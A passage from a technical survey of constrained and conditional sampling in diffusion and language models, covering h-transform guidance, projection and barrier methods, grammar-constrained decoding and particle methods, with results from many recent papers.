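Guo and colleagues learn the gradient separately. They begin with a martingale loss, so called because h is a martingale along the base model's runs:

E[ ∫₀¹ ( f(t,Xₜ) − Y )² dt ].

This applies the regression above to trajectories and recovers h under the model. All the runs come from the unchanged base model, whereas many control methods must keep simulating the process they are training. But if E has probability one in a thousand, a thousand runs contain only one success on average.

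A second network, q, then learns ∇h. Over a short time Δ, the random part of the change in X is g·√Δ·ε, and h changes by about g·√Δ·∇h·ε. The product of the two changes averages g²·Δ·∇h. This is their covariation, and it gives the covariation loss:

E[ ∫₀¹ | (change in ĥ)·(change in X)/(g²·Δ) − q(t,Xₜ) |² dt ],

where ĥ is the h that the first network has learned. The sampler uses q/ĥ as its correction.

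In the running example, q learns the mean slope of ĥ over the positions the next step can reach. If a step has standard deviation 0.1, this averaging almost completely removes the ripple in the earlier example. Broader errors in ĥ remain, and the sampler still has to divide by ĥ.

#### The error bounds

Suppose the learned correction is never more than η away from the exact one. For a process with noise strength 1, Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the output and D(·|E) by

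(3/(2ρ))·δ₀ + ( 3ε/(2ρ) + η )·√(T/2).

Here ρ is a lower bound on D(E), δ₀ is the error in the starting noise, ε is the root-mean-square error of the score, and T is the length of the run. The factor 1/ρ magnifies the base model's errors but not η. The bound in Wasserstein distance also grows in proportion to η.

The condition on η is hard to meet because training controls only the average error along base trajectories. Trajectories that end in a rare event E pass through regions the base model seldom visits, and the average squared error there can be 1/P(E) times as large. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network learns the correction accurately everywhere. They also give no explicit rate at which the covariation computed from ĥ approaches the true one.

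#### The experiments

One of their tests repeats the running example on another scale, with a normal variable of mean 1 and standard deviation 2 conditioned to exceed 3. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target was 0.069 with the martingale loss alone and 0.044 with the covariation loss added. Both gaps are small, but the statistical test still rejects the hypothesis that either sampler is exact, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁹. In two dimensions, with both coordinates conditioned to exceed 1, the covariation loss reduced the Wasserstein distance to the target from 0.345 to 0.077.

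The ranking of the two losses reversed on financial data. Guo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 64-day windows of returns for Apple, Amazon, Tesla and JPMorgan, then conditioned it on Tesla's log-return over the last ten days being below −10 per cent. In the real windows that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio had an average return of −2.9 per cent over the last five days. The martingale loss gave average returns between −3.4 and −1.7 per cent, depending on the guidance scale, and the covariation loss gave average returns between −0.4 and 0.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that the second network depends on the accuracy of the first.

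The guidance scales in that test were 150 to 400 for the martingale loss and 2 to 4 for the covariation loss, so neither method targeted the exact conditioned law. Another test conditioned an exponential variable with mean 1 to exceed 1, and about 9 per cent of the samples still fell below 1. The paper presents these samples as more realistic than a strict cut-off. Its theorem that every run ends in E applies to the exact h.

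### Learning the correction directly

Denker, Didi and colleagues (2024), in *DEFT*, skip h and train a small network c to output the correction itself. They need pairs of a clean sample and its condition y, such as a photograph and a blurred copy. After adding noise ε to the clean sample, they minimize

| ε̂(xₜ) + c(xₜ,y) − ε |²,

where ε̂ is the frozen base model's prediction of the noise. The best prediction of ε from both xₜ and y corresponds to the conditioned score, so c learns whatever the base model's prediction lacks. That includes the base model's own errors. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, this method therefore targets the conditioned law of the data even when the base score is wrong.

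The added network is usually 4 to 9 per cent of the base model's size, and training never differentiates through the base model. Denker and colleagues report sampling up to 1.6 times as fast as existing methods on image reconstruction. Baker and colleagues extend the approach to models that generate whole functions. For a pass/fail event, this regression can use only the samples that pass, whereas the regression for h can use every labelled sample.

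Doob's matching keeps a single network for h and trains it on the squared error plus a penalty on its gradient. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the learned h and its gradient then both converge to the true ones, and bounds the error of the final samples in Wasserstein distance. If the data lie in a linear subspace, the convergence rate depends on the dimension of that subspace instead of the number of pixels.

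The proofs assume that the weight w of a finished sample stays above some positive constant, which keeps h away from zero and makes it safe to divide by h. A hard event has weight 0 outside E, so Chang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it. Giving failures a weight of 0.01 instead would leave 5 per cent of the samples in the running example outside E.

### How hard to push each sample

Many guidance methods rescale the gradient to a fixed length, which makes the correction equally strong for every sample. The exact correction is large for trajectories that would otherwise fail and nearly zero for those almost certain to succeed.

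Jaiswal and Farooque tested how much this variation matters on CIFAR-10 images, using the red-pixel constraint and a second constraint that the top half be brighter than the bottom half by a set amount. They measured the average size of the push at each noise level under ordinary classifier guidance at a scale of 2. They then gave every image a push of that average size in its own gradient direction. This kept the average the same at each noise level and removed only the variation in size between images.

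| Rule | Red pixels: passed | Bright top half: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal push for every image | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Push proportional to 1/h, same average | 89.0% | 94.3% |

Across three independently trained classifiers, equalizing the push led to a loss of 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, while image quality hardly changed. Making the push proportional to 1/h recovered 35 to 69 per cent of the loss, and the rest comes from differences in the slope of h. The equal push also did worse in all 26 further configurations, by 1.1 to 22.4 points. These included other scales and samplers, images of cats and ships, and a molecular filter, for which the loss was at most 2.7 points.

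### Pass rates and exactness

The trained network greatly reduces the sampling time needed to satisfy rare constraints. Jaiswal and Farooque raised the red-pixel threshold until only 1.7 per cent of unguided images passed, so rejection sampling would need about 59 draws per accepted image. With guidance, 95.5 to 99.0 per cent of images passed, and each passing image took 53 to 55 times less sampling time than with rejection sampling. Training took about seven minutes, roughly the time rejection sampling needs to produce two dozen accepted images.

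| Base model | Constraint | Guidance scale | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | More than 61% red pixels | 2 | 1.7% | 95.5–99.0% |
| QM9 (small molecules) | Limits on weight and hydrogen bonding | 10 | 54.3% | 96.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Almost no colour | 75 | 7.2% | 60.0% |

None of these samplers targets P(·|E). The correction is exact only with a scale of 1, an exact score, an exact h and the right starting noise, in which case every constrained sample would pass. With the learned h at a scale of 1, 80.3 per cent of images passed the ordinary red-pixel test and 90.9 per cent passed the brightness test. A larger scale raises the pass rate but does not restore the right proportions inside E. As with classifier-free guidance, a larger scale gives too little weight to trajectories that need a lot of steering.

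On QM9, the share of distinct molecules fell from 98.0 per cent without guidance to 83.2 per cent at a guidance scale of 10 and 63.2 per cent at 50. SVDD, which chooses among several candidates at each step, passed 96.0 per cent of the time with 97.8 per cent distinct molecules. However, its sample was half as large, which makes duplicates less likely, and it took 7.4 times as long as the model's standard sampler. Guidance also changed only the atoms' features, not the score for the bonds, so it would have been incomplete even at a scale of 1.

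On Stable Diffusion, Jaiswal and Farooque added the correction to classifier-free guidance at a scale of 7.5, which had already changed the target. Selecting among candidates reached only 9.0 per cent, with 16 times the computation. But a classifier with gradients of fixed length reached 65.1 per cent at its best scale, compared with 60.0 per cent for the unscaled correction. They therefore do not claim that their result about step sizes holds for this model.

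### Combining separately learned constraints

A user who has trained a separate network for each of two constraints can impose both by adding the two corrections. The sum is exact if, at every time, satisfying one constraint is independent of satisfying the other given the noisy sample. The probability of satisfying both is then h₁·h₂, the product of the individual probabilities, and the gradient of its logarithm is ∇log h₁ + ∇log h₂.

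Otherwise, the sum is only an approximation. If we require the normal variable in the running example to exceed 1 and stay below 2, the separate corrections at the start are 1.525 and −0.055, which add up to 1.47. The exact correction for the interval is 1.38. If the two constraints are identical, adding their corrections is the same as using a guidance scale of 2.

Jaiswal and Farooque tried three combinations of constraints. On QM9, the share of molecules that passed the filter and contained a ring rose from 39.6 to 78.3 per cent. The share of handwritten digits that were both even and greater than 5 rose from 16.1 to 67.3 per cent, and to 74.3 per cent with double weight on evenness. The hardest pair was many red pixels and low average colour saturation, which tend to exclude each other and occur together in only 1.28 per cent of the training images. The share of images with both rose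 from 0.5 to 83.4 per cent. All three results used scales of 10 or 20, at which the summed correction would not be exact even for independent constraints.

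## Feasibility constraints and the difference between satisfying and sampling

Guidance with a learned correction can leave a few per cent of outputs outside E. That is too many for some feasibility constraints, such as a limit on how abruptly a robot may move, so researchers have built samplers that enforce the constraint directly. Their papers usually report how many outputs lie in E. Conditioning also requires the outputs to have the right relative probabilities inside E, and a method can nearly meet one of these requirements while failing the other.

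Projection in the running example satisfies the constraint but does not sample from the conditioned law, since it leaves 84 per cent of the outputs at exactly 1. A sampler that follows P(·|E) exactly also satisfies the constraint, and one within total variation distance δ of P(·|E) violates it with probability at most δ. But samples can all violate the constraint even when each is very close to a correct one. For example, if we draw two standard normal variables X and Y conditioned on X − Y = 0 and add an independent error of about 0.001 to each, the resulting pairs are spread along the line X = Y in almost the right proportions, but none of them lies on it.

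### Projecting at every step

Projected diffusion moves the sample to the nearest feasible point after every step. Luan, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation*, write the update as

new x = Π( x + δ·∇ log p(x) + √(2δ)·ε ),

where Π returns the nearest point of E and δ is the step size. Without Π, this is Langevin dynamics, which settles into the law p. With Π, it can settle into the conditioned law if E is convex, log p is concave, the steps are small and the walk is long. The running example meets the first two conditions.

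A diffusion sampler, however, changes the noise level at every step, so it never reaches equilibrium. In the running example, projecting the Brownian motion after each small step gives the same process that reconstruction guidance approaches as the threshold sharpens. Its mean is 1.80, whereas the conditional mean is 1.525.

Projection also needs a fast way to find the nearest feasible point. Luan and colleagues illustrate how to combine projection with a cost, using two blocks of lengths 6 and 2 in a corridor of length 9. Separate models generate the two positions, and each tends to place its block in the middle. With the long block there, only 1.5 units remain on either side, too little for the short one. They therefore add a cost for overlap, which pushes the blocks apart, and use projection only to keep them in the corridor. Similarly, for groups of robots, they use projection to enforce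 speed limits as a hard constraint and a cost to discourage collisions as a soft one.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, attribute three failures to projection-based samplers:

- The outputs can violate the constraint. Most nonlinear constraints have no formula for the nearest feasible point, and an iterative solver may stop short of it.
- The outputs can have the wrong distribution, because repeated projection draws samples towards whichever feasible points are nearest.
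- The outputs can be unlike anything the base model generates. For example, changing a few values of a smooth curve to match a measurement can leave jumps in it.

### Where the error enters for linear constraints

The second failure is easiest to analyse when the constraint is linear, as in filling a gap in a photograph or enlarging a small picture. Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints*, split the clean sample into a measured part, which the constraint fixes at b, and an unmeasured part. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the conditioned score in the measured directions is exactly (b − x)/σ², where x is the measured part of the noisy sample. In the unmeasured directions, the conditioned score depends on how the two parts are related, but projection-based samplers use the base model's score instead.

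They show the effect with a base law on three points: (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with probability 0.125, and (0, 5) with probability 0.75. Conditioning on equal coordinates should give the first two points probability 0.5 each. But at high noise, the base score pulls samples towards the overall average, (0, 3.75). Along the line of equal coordinates, the pull is towards (1.875, 1.875), whereas the conditioned average is (0, 0). The samples still end on the line, but the third point, which violates the constraint, has distorted their distribution.

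Aghapour and colleagues prove that the error from this substitution, measured as an average KL divergence between path laws, is at most

I( unmeasured part; measured part | noisy sample at the start ).

This is the mutual information that remains between the two parts once we know the noisy sample. In the three-point example, it is 0.56 nats at pure noise. At σ = 0.5, it is practically zero, because we can already tell from the noisy sample which point it came from.

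Their sampler therefore starts at an intermediate noise level. It draws the noisy measured part from its exact distribution, then runs Langevin dynamics in the unmeasured directions to find a compatible unmeasured part. It denoises the result with the exact score in the measured directions and the base score in the others. The starting point is approximate, and they bound its error separately under further assumptions.

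They compared the sampler with DDNM, a projection-based method that uses the same split score from pure noise onwards. Both methods could make up to 100 network calls per picture. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

| Task | DDNM | Langevin start |
|---|---|---|
| Missing square, varied photographs (ImageNet) | 29.00 | 20.91 |
| Eightfold enlargement, ImageNet | 60.74 | 45.57 |
| Eightfold enlargement, churches | 28.80 | 21.03 |
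| Eightfold enlargement, faces | 33.88 | 29.58 |

Since both methods enforce the measurement, the differences come from how they fill in the rest of each picture. But FID pools all the pictures, so it can't show whether the completions of any one damaged picture have the right probabilities.

### Predict, project and renoise

For nonlinear constraints, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe propose a loop that they call Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR). At each noise level, it takes an ordinary denoising step and then repeats two operations M times:

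1. Project: an optimizer adjusts the noisy sample until the clean sample that the network predicts from it satisfies the constraint as nearly as possible.
2. Renoise: the program adds fresh noise of the current level to that prediction.

The optimizer changes the network's input rather than its output, so the corrected sample still comes from the network and tends to stay realistic. In one experiment, correcting the output directly produced samples with jumps, and none satisfied the constraint.

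The loop approximates an ideal procedure that would sample correctly. Instead of projecting, the ideal procedure draws a clean sample from the conditional distribution given the noisy sample and E. If the noisy sample already has the right distribution for its noise level, the new clean sample follows P(·|E), and adding fresh noise restores the noisy distribution. Because Gaussian noise can reach every point, this is the only noisy distribution that the procedure preserves, and repeating the procedure converges to it from any start. The proof assumes that P(E) is positive, but the experiments use equality constraints, which have probability zero.

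PPR replaces the random draw with a single prediction. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the resulting error by a term that shrinks exponentially as M grows and a second term that repetition cannot remove.

We can calculate the second effect for two standard normal variables conditioned on X − Y = 0. The position along the line, (X + Y)/√2, should have variance 1. At noise level σ, the network's prediction divides the noisy position by 1 + σ². If the predictions have variance v, adding noise and predicting again changes the variance to (v + σ²)/(1 + σ²)². Repeating this at the same noise level makes the variance converge to 1/(2 + σ²). At low noise, this is about half the correct variance, although every prediction satisfies the constraint.

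#### Curves in the plane

The first experiment used two base distributions in the plane and, for each, 12 random curves on which samples had to lie. To compare distributions, the researchers mixed generated points with reference points, linked each point to its nearest neighbours and counted the links between the two groups. These should make up a share of 0.5 of all links if the distributions agree.

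| Method | Outputs in E | Share of mixed links |
|---|---|---|
| PPR | 79.0% | 0.375 |
| HDC (corrects the predicted clean sample, then renoises) | 30.3% | 0.375 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 1.0% | 0.279 |
| Projected diffusion | 1.4% | 0.002 |

PPR and HDC match the reference distribution equally well, even though PPR satisfies the constraint more than twice as often. Neither reaches 0.5. Increasing the projection's optimizer iterations from 4 to 32 left PPR's share of mixed links at about 0.37.

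The reference distribution depends on how one writes the constraint. Each curve is the set where some function f is zero. The researchers accepted base samples with 1 − exp(−f²) ≤ 0.01, or |f| below about 0.1, and then moved them closer to the curve. The accepted band is wider where f changes slowly, so those stretches of the curve receive more reference points. Another function with the same zero set would distribute the points differently along the curve, as in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

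#### Chaotic waves and weather

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes chaotic waves, such as those in a flame front. The base model generates whole solutions on a grid of 128 positions by 128 times. The constraint requires the sine of the solution at three of those times to match that of a hidden test solution. The equation is deterministic, so good samples should lie close to the hidden solution.

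Ranking methods by pass rate can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. PPR had the highest pass rate, with 82.7 per cent of its samples meeting the constraint, and a typical error of 0.503. The method with the next highest pass rate, 8.2 per cent, had an error of 1.035. Trust sampling, which also projects through the network, never met the constraint but had the second-smallest error, 0.614.

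A second test required the solution's spatial average to stay at zero. All of PPR's samples passed because the researchers set the tolerance at the largest violation among them. Only 0.4 per cent of the test solutions passed at the resolution used for training. Conditioning on passing would mostly select solutions with small rounding errors, so the test measures numerical precision rather than agreement with a conditioned law.

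The weather test used Appa, a model that generates 24 hours of global weather with about 10⁸ numbers per hourly state. The constraint fixed the state at noon. Averaged over 32 samples for each of four dates, the error in surface temperature was 1.40 K for PPR, 1.54 K for MMPS, and 3.0 to 4.9 K for the other methods.

However, PPR's samples varied too little. In a well-calibrated forecast, the ratio of the samples' spread to the error of their average is 1. For temperature, it was 0.59 with PPR and 0.75 with MMPS, and PPR also had the lower ratio for wind, air pressure and rainfall. A method that replaces a random draw with a single prediction could be expected to lose variation.

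### Tightening the constraint gradually

A sampler can also let the noisy sample violate the constraint at first and reduce the allowed violation to zero by the end. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes E by a smooth barrier function b that is non-negative exactly on E. It adds an allowance r(t), which starts at least as large as the initial violation and falls to 0 at t = 1. The sample must stay in the tube where B = b(x) + r(t) is non-negative.

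At each step, the program computes the base model's move, including its random noise, and checks whether

new B ≥ (1 − αΔ)·old B,

where Δ is the step size and α controls how fast B may fall. If the move passes, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction that meets the condition, which points along the gradient of b. As long as αΔ is at most 1, B never becomes negative, and at t = 1 the allowance is gone, so the finished sample lies in E. This argument does not require E to be convex.

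Gadginmath and colleagues report that every sample satisfied its constraint in their main experiments. Their theorem covers the exact condition, but the algorithm solves a linear approximation of it, so the 100 per cent success rate is partly an experimental result. In one test, a robot arm pushed a block to a target, with a limit on sudden changes in its planned path. The original model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, while the controlled model never did, and both earned an average reward of 0.92. The control increased the time per plan from 47 to 63 milliseconds. When they used image classifiers as barriers for unsafe content, the method sometimes failed because the classifier scored unsafe pictures as safe.

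#### Why small corrections can add up to the wrong law

In the running example, b(x) = x − 1 and the allowance can be 1 − t, so the Brownian motion has to stay above the line x = t. With α = 0.5, the value used in the paper, the samples have a mean of about 4.1 with 100 steps and about 12 with 1,000. Every sample satisfies the constraint, but the correct mean is 1.525.

This happens because the condition hardly allows B to fall. The correction cancels almost every downward noise step and leaves the upward ones alone, so the sample keeps climbing. Finer steps make this worse because the total length of the upward steps grows. The mean is 1.37 with 100 steps and the loosest setting, αΔ = 1. The paper's experiments use barriers with a maximum value, so their samples cannot keep climbing in this way.

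Gadginmath and colleagues justify using the smallest correction with a bound on the KL divergence from the base law, in which each step adds a term proportional to the squared correction. They acknowledge that minimizing each term separately is greedy and need not minimize the total. The h-transform does minimize the total. In the running example, it applies a correction from the start, whereas the barrier method applies none until a step breaks its condition.

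The bound also has a weakness, because its proof treats the correction as a shift independent of the step's noise, but the program computes the correction from that noise. In the running example, about half of the controlled steps land exactly on the limit. An uncontrolled step does so with probability zero, so the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled path laws is infinite.

The image-quality test required a particular window in generated pictures of bedrooms. It compared 500 controlled pictures with 500 uncontrolled ones, with the window region covered. The FID was about 47 for each of four ways of shrinking the allowance. A measure of variety fell from 7.35 without control to about 6.6 with it.

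These numbers come from comparing the pictures with the base law, so they don't measure whether the pictures follow the conditioned law. A window of a certain style makes some rooms more likely than others, so exact conditioning should also change the rest of the picture and may reduce its variety. The paper also gives no FID between two sets of uncontrolled pictures, which would show how much of the 47 comes from the small sample. The experiment does support the claim that the choice among the four schedules hardly affects quality.

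### Proteins that must form particular bonds

In protein design, a structure can satisfy the stated constraint and still be useless. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop similar to PPR's. Each pass predicts the clean structure, moves it towards the feasible set E and adds noise for the next step. The correction balances distance from the prediction against distance from E, with more weight on E as the noise decreases. It alternates between local geometry, such as bond lengths along the chain, and global requirements, such as contacts between distant parts.

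In the harder task, the program extends a PDZ domain, a small protein module that grips the tail of another protein, so that it also grips the tail from the other side. This requires hydrogen bonds with lengths of 2.9 ± 0.2 ångströms and two angles within 10 degrees of their ideal values. Each method generated 31,000 structures for 31 targets. In the easier task, the protein must fit inside a box while avoiding a cone-shaped region. Every method used the same base model, RFdiffusion.

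| Task and method | Satisfied the constraint | Also realistic |
|---|---|---|
| PDZ, standard RFdiffusion | 0% | 0% |
| PDZ, constrained method | 100% | 21.0% |
| Box and cone, best alternative | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| Box and cone, constrained method | 100% | 97.8% |

The method is useful, since none of the three alternatives produced a valid PDZ design. But 79 per cent of its PDZ designs met the bonding constraint but lacked a realistic structure. The share of usable designs reached 83 per cent for targets well suited to the task.

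Christopher and colleagues name the conditioned law as their target, but their guarantees concern the distance from E and their experiments measure validity, realism and variety. Comparing the designs with exact conditioned samples would take a lot of computation. The standard model failed in all 31,000 attempts on these targets, so its average chance of success is probably below one in 10,000.

### When the training data already satisfy the constraint

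Sometimes all the training data lie in E, and the base model generates samples outside it only because of its own errors. For example, recorded cars stay on the road, but a traffic model may generate some that are off it. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* by training a small additional network while keeping the base model fixed.

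MBM++ evaluates a differentiable penalty for violations at the predicted clean sample. A small network feeds the penalty's gradient into the base model, and the method also subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the output. This multiple is zero at pure noise and grows without limit as the noise disappears. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss on the original data, so the target is the data distribution rather than P(·|E). The two can differ. For example, conditioning a faulty traffic model on staying on the road would preserve its other errors.

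An earlier version evaluated the penalty at the noisy sample, where it may have little meaning. Liang and colleagues prove that the two gradients agree in the limit of vanishing noise, but this result does not cover the earlier steps that determine the coarse structure. They tested the method on traffic scenes and on simulations in which ten balls bounce in a box without overlapping or crossing the walls. The training set for the balls held 100,000 scenarios of 100 time steps each. They describe the outcome as a different compromise between satisfying the constraint and sample quality, so training on valid data did not remove the trade-off.

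## Semantic and grammatical constraints in language models

A language model can often satisfy a hard constraint exactly, because a program can remove every token that would break it before the model draws the next one. But this does not usually produce the conditioned law. Let h(y) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial text y, ends with a text in E. The h-transform gives the next token v the probability

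p(v | y, E) = p(v | y)·h(yv)/h(y),

where yv is y with v appended.

Suppose a language model chooses the first token of a text from A and B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Only 1 per cent of its texts that begin with A are valid, while all of those that begin with B are. The model writes a valid text with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so conditioning on validity lowers the probability of A to 0.009/0.109, or about 8.3 per cent. A program that removes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid text keeps both A and B, and the probability of A stays at 90 per cent.

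### Valid text in the wrong proportions

Grammar-constrained decoding restricts a language model's output using a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings of a language, such as the database language SQL. At each step, the decoder masks the tokens that would make a valid text impossible by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes GreatGramma, a program that computes this mask exactly. A correct mask guarantees that finished texts are valid, but not that they have the right probabilities.

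Masking in effect sets h to 1 wherever it is positive. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that a masked step agrees with the conditioned one only if h is the same after every remaining token. Otherwise, the KL divergence of the masked step from the conditioned one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest of these h values to the smallest. In the two-token example, the bound is log 100 = 4.6 nats and the actual divergence is 1.93 nats.

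*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model assigns every string the same probability, conditioning gives each valid string probability 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Masking allows either digit first, but after a 0 it forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time, and each of the others about 3 per cent of the time.

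*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which saves time by having a faster model draft tokens for the main model to check. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask but trains the model with it in place, using rewards for whole texts. Training can teach the model to avoid tokens like A, but the result then depends on the reward.

### Weighting the masked texts

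The mask also provides the information needed to correct the distortion. Let L be the total probability of the tokens that survive the mask at a given step. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by L, so masked sampling produces a text with probability equal to its base probability divided by the product of the L's from every step. Weighting each text by that product restores the right proportions. If the token after A decides whether the text is valid, L is 0.01 at that step. Texts that begin with A then get weight 0.01 and texts that begin with B get weight 1, which brings A's share back to 8.3 per cent.

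Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use these weights in a particle method. Each particle is a partial text that the method extends under the mask. The weights also include semantic checks that would take too long to run on every possible next token. One such check runs a partial Python program and rejects it if it crashes.

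The experiments used ten particles on four tasks. The score is the share of correct answers, except in the molecule task, where it measures how drug-like a molecule is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Base model | Grammar mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data science in Python | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
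| Database queries in SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

Much of the improvement comes from the semantic checks, which narrow E and so change the target. Loula and colleagues found only modest gains from correcting the weights, and suggest that masking causes less distortion in these tasks than in ordinary prose. To test the sampling, they estimated how far each method was from its target on one representative problem per task. Leaving out the weight correction made the approximation significantly worse in all four tasks.

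Particles can also make a small model useful for a narrow purpose. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) used them to make a language tutor produce particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". This raised the success rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 58 to 98 per cent. They always kept the particle with the highest weight, so the success rate measures how often the texts satisfy the constraint, not whether they follow the conditioned law.

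### Learning h when success is rare

A network can learn h from finished texts, but it learns little if almost none of them meet the constraint. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) studied this problem in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using a story model with 33 million parameters. As a test case, they weighted each story by the tenth power of a classifier's probability that it is toxic, and rejection sampling accepted 0.06 per cent of stories.

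Their method alternates between training the story model on samples from a particle method, which makes toxic stories more common, and training a new estimate of h for the changed model. The weights include the ratio of the original model's probability to the changed model's, so the target stays the same. Over two rounds, the KL divergence of the target from the guided model, before any resampling, fell from 7.97 to 7.03 and then to 7.02 nats.

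The second round therefore hardly helped by this measure. The acceptance rate and the average toxicity of accepted stories imply that the target's divergence from the original model is at most about 6.5 nats, so the guided model on its own seems to cover the target less well than the unguided one. With resampling, however, the stories' average toxicity moved closer to the target's with each round, even with few particles.

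### Rewriting a text until the proportions are right

A Markov chain method corrects one valid text by repeatedly rewriting it. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for scripts that test SQLite, a database program. Only 2 of 500 samples met the required grammar, so rejection sampling would take about 250 draws per valid script.

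Their method starts with a masked text w. It keeps the beginning up to a random position and writes a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate w′. It then replaces w with w′ with probability

min{ 1, P(w′)·q(w|w′) / ( P(w)·q(w′|w) ) },

where q(w′|w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. The unknown P(E) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Every text in the chain is valid, and the chain converges to P(·|E) if it has some chance of rewriting the whole text at each step.

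Convergence can be slow when masked sampling produces the wrong texts too often. In the two-token example, suppose every step proposes an entirely new text. The chain always accepts a move from A to B, but masked sampling proposes B only a tenth of the time. After ten steps, A's share has fallen from 90 to 34 per cent, still far above its correct share of 8.3 per cent.

On benchmark problems, ten steps of this restarting version reduced the estimated KL divergence by a factor of 5.07 compared with masking. Choosing the position uniformly reduced it by a factor of 2.11, and favouring positions where the model was uncertain reduced it by a factor of 2.42. An earlier method that learns the chance of a valid ending from previous samples can need thousands of them. With 100 samples on the SQLite task, it was further from the target than masking.

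Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues then gave 100 scripts from each method to a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by mutating test inputs. After an hour, the fuzzer had executed 33.7 per cent of SQLite's code branches when it started from scripts from the best version of the chain, compared with 28.3 per cent for masked scripts. More accurate sampling therefore helped compared with masking, but the best version of the chain, which favoured uncertain positions, matched the conditioned law less closely than the version that restarted. The study covered one language model and two programs.

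### Small errors over many tokens

A learned h is always somewhat wrong, and the errors can add up over a long text. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* with three equally likely letters, a, b and c, where a text is valid if it contains no c. Among valid texts, a and b should be equally common. Suppose the estimate of h is 10 per cent too high after every a and otherwise exact. Each letter is then an a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent rather than 50.

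This error is hard to notice in a short text. The total variation distance from the conditioned law is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every text still satisfies the constraint, so testing the constraint would never reveal the error. For a relative error ε and a text of H tokens, the distance grows in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) derives a general bound for guiding a single text of H tokens, which is informative only when the error per step is below 1/(2H), or 0.0005 for 1,000 tokens.

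An estimate ĥ of h can be accurate to within a factor of two and still fail to guide sampling. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, ĥ reflects the quality of each token only after the next one is added, so it can't help choose the current token, and guidance leaves the base law unchanged. The estimate does reveal when the previous token was a mistake, which a sampler can use if it can backtrack.

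#### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, can delete the last token as well as add a new one. From a partial text y, it adds token v with probability proportional to p(v|y)·ĥ(yv) and deletes the last token with probability proportional to ĥ(y). (Half the time it does neither, which prevents the walk from oscillating.)

The method is exact in the long run even if ĥ is wrong for unfinished texts. The partial texts form a tree in which the branch leading to y has weight p(y)·ĥ(y). The walk chooses among the branches at its current position in proportion to their weights, and in the long run it visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A finished text x has only one branch, the one leading to it. If the program checks finished texts exactly, that branch has weight p(x) when x is valid and 0 otherwise, so the finished texts it visits follow P(·|E) in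 the long run.

This method takes longer to run. If ĥ is always within a constant factor of h, producing a finished text takes on the order of H³ steps, and a refinement reduces this to H². For 1,000 tokens, even the refined version takes on the order of a million steps instead of a thousand. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the result.

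They tested this version on writing test cases for Python functions, with 1,000 correct outputs from each method in each of 20 runs. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with ordinary guidance. The share of distinct outputs was almost the same, at 37.4 and 37.0 per cent.

#### Using more particles

Particle methods can also limit the damage from an imperfect ĥ. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with N particles the total variation distance is at most

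√( H²·C·(D + 1)/N ).

Here C is the largest factor by which the exact correction raises any token's probability, and D bounds the error in ĥ, measured by a χ²-divergence. With a perfect ĥ, C = 2 and 100 tokens, the bound requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1, though fewer may be enough. Golowich and colleagues also prove that no particle method without lookahead can work at every length with a fixed number of particles, even if ĥ is always within a constant factor of h.

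On most problems in a standard mathematics benchmark, the method with 32 particles outperformed picking the best of 32 complete answers. Although a more accurate ĥ makes the sampling more accurate, it did not lead to more correct answers, and the less accurate estimates often did better.

### Revealing several tokens at once

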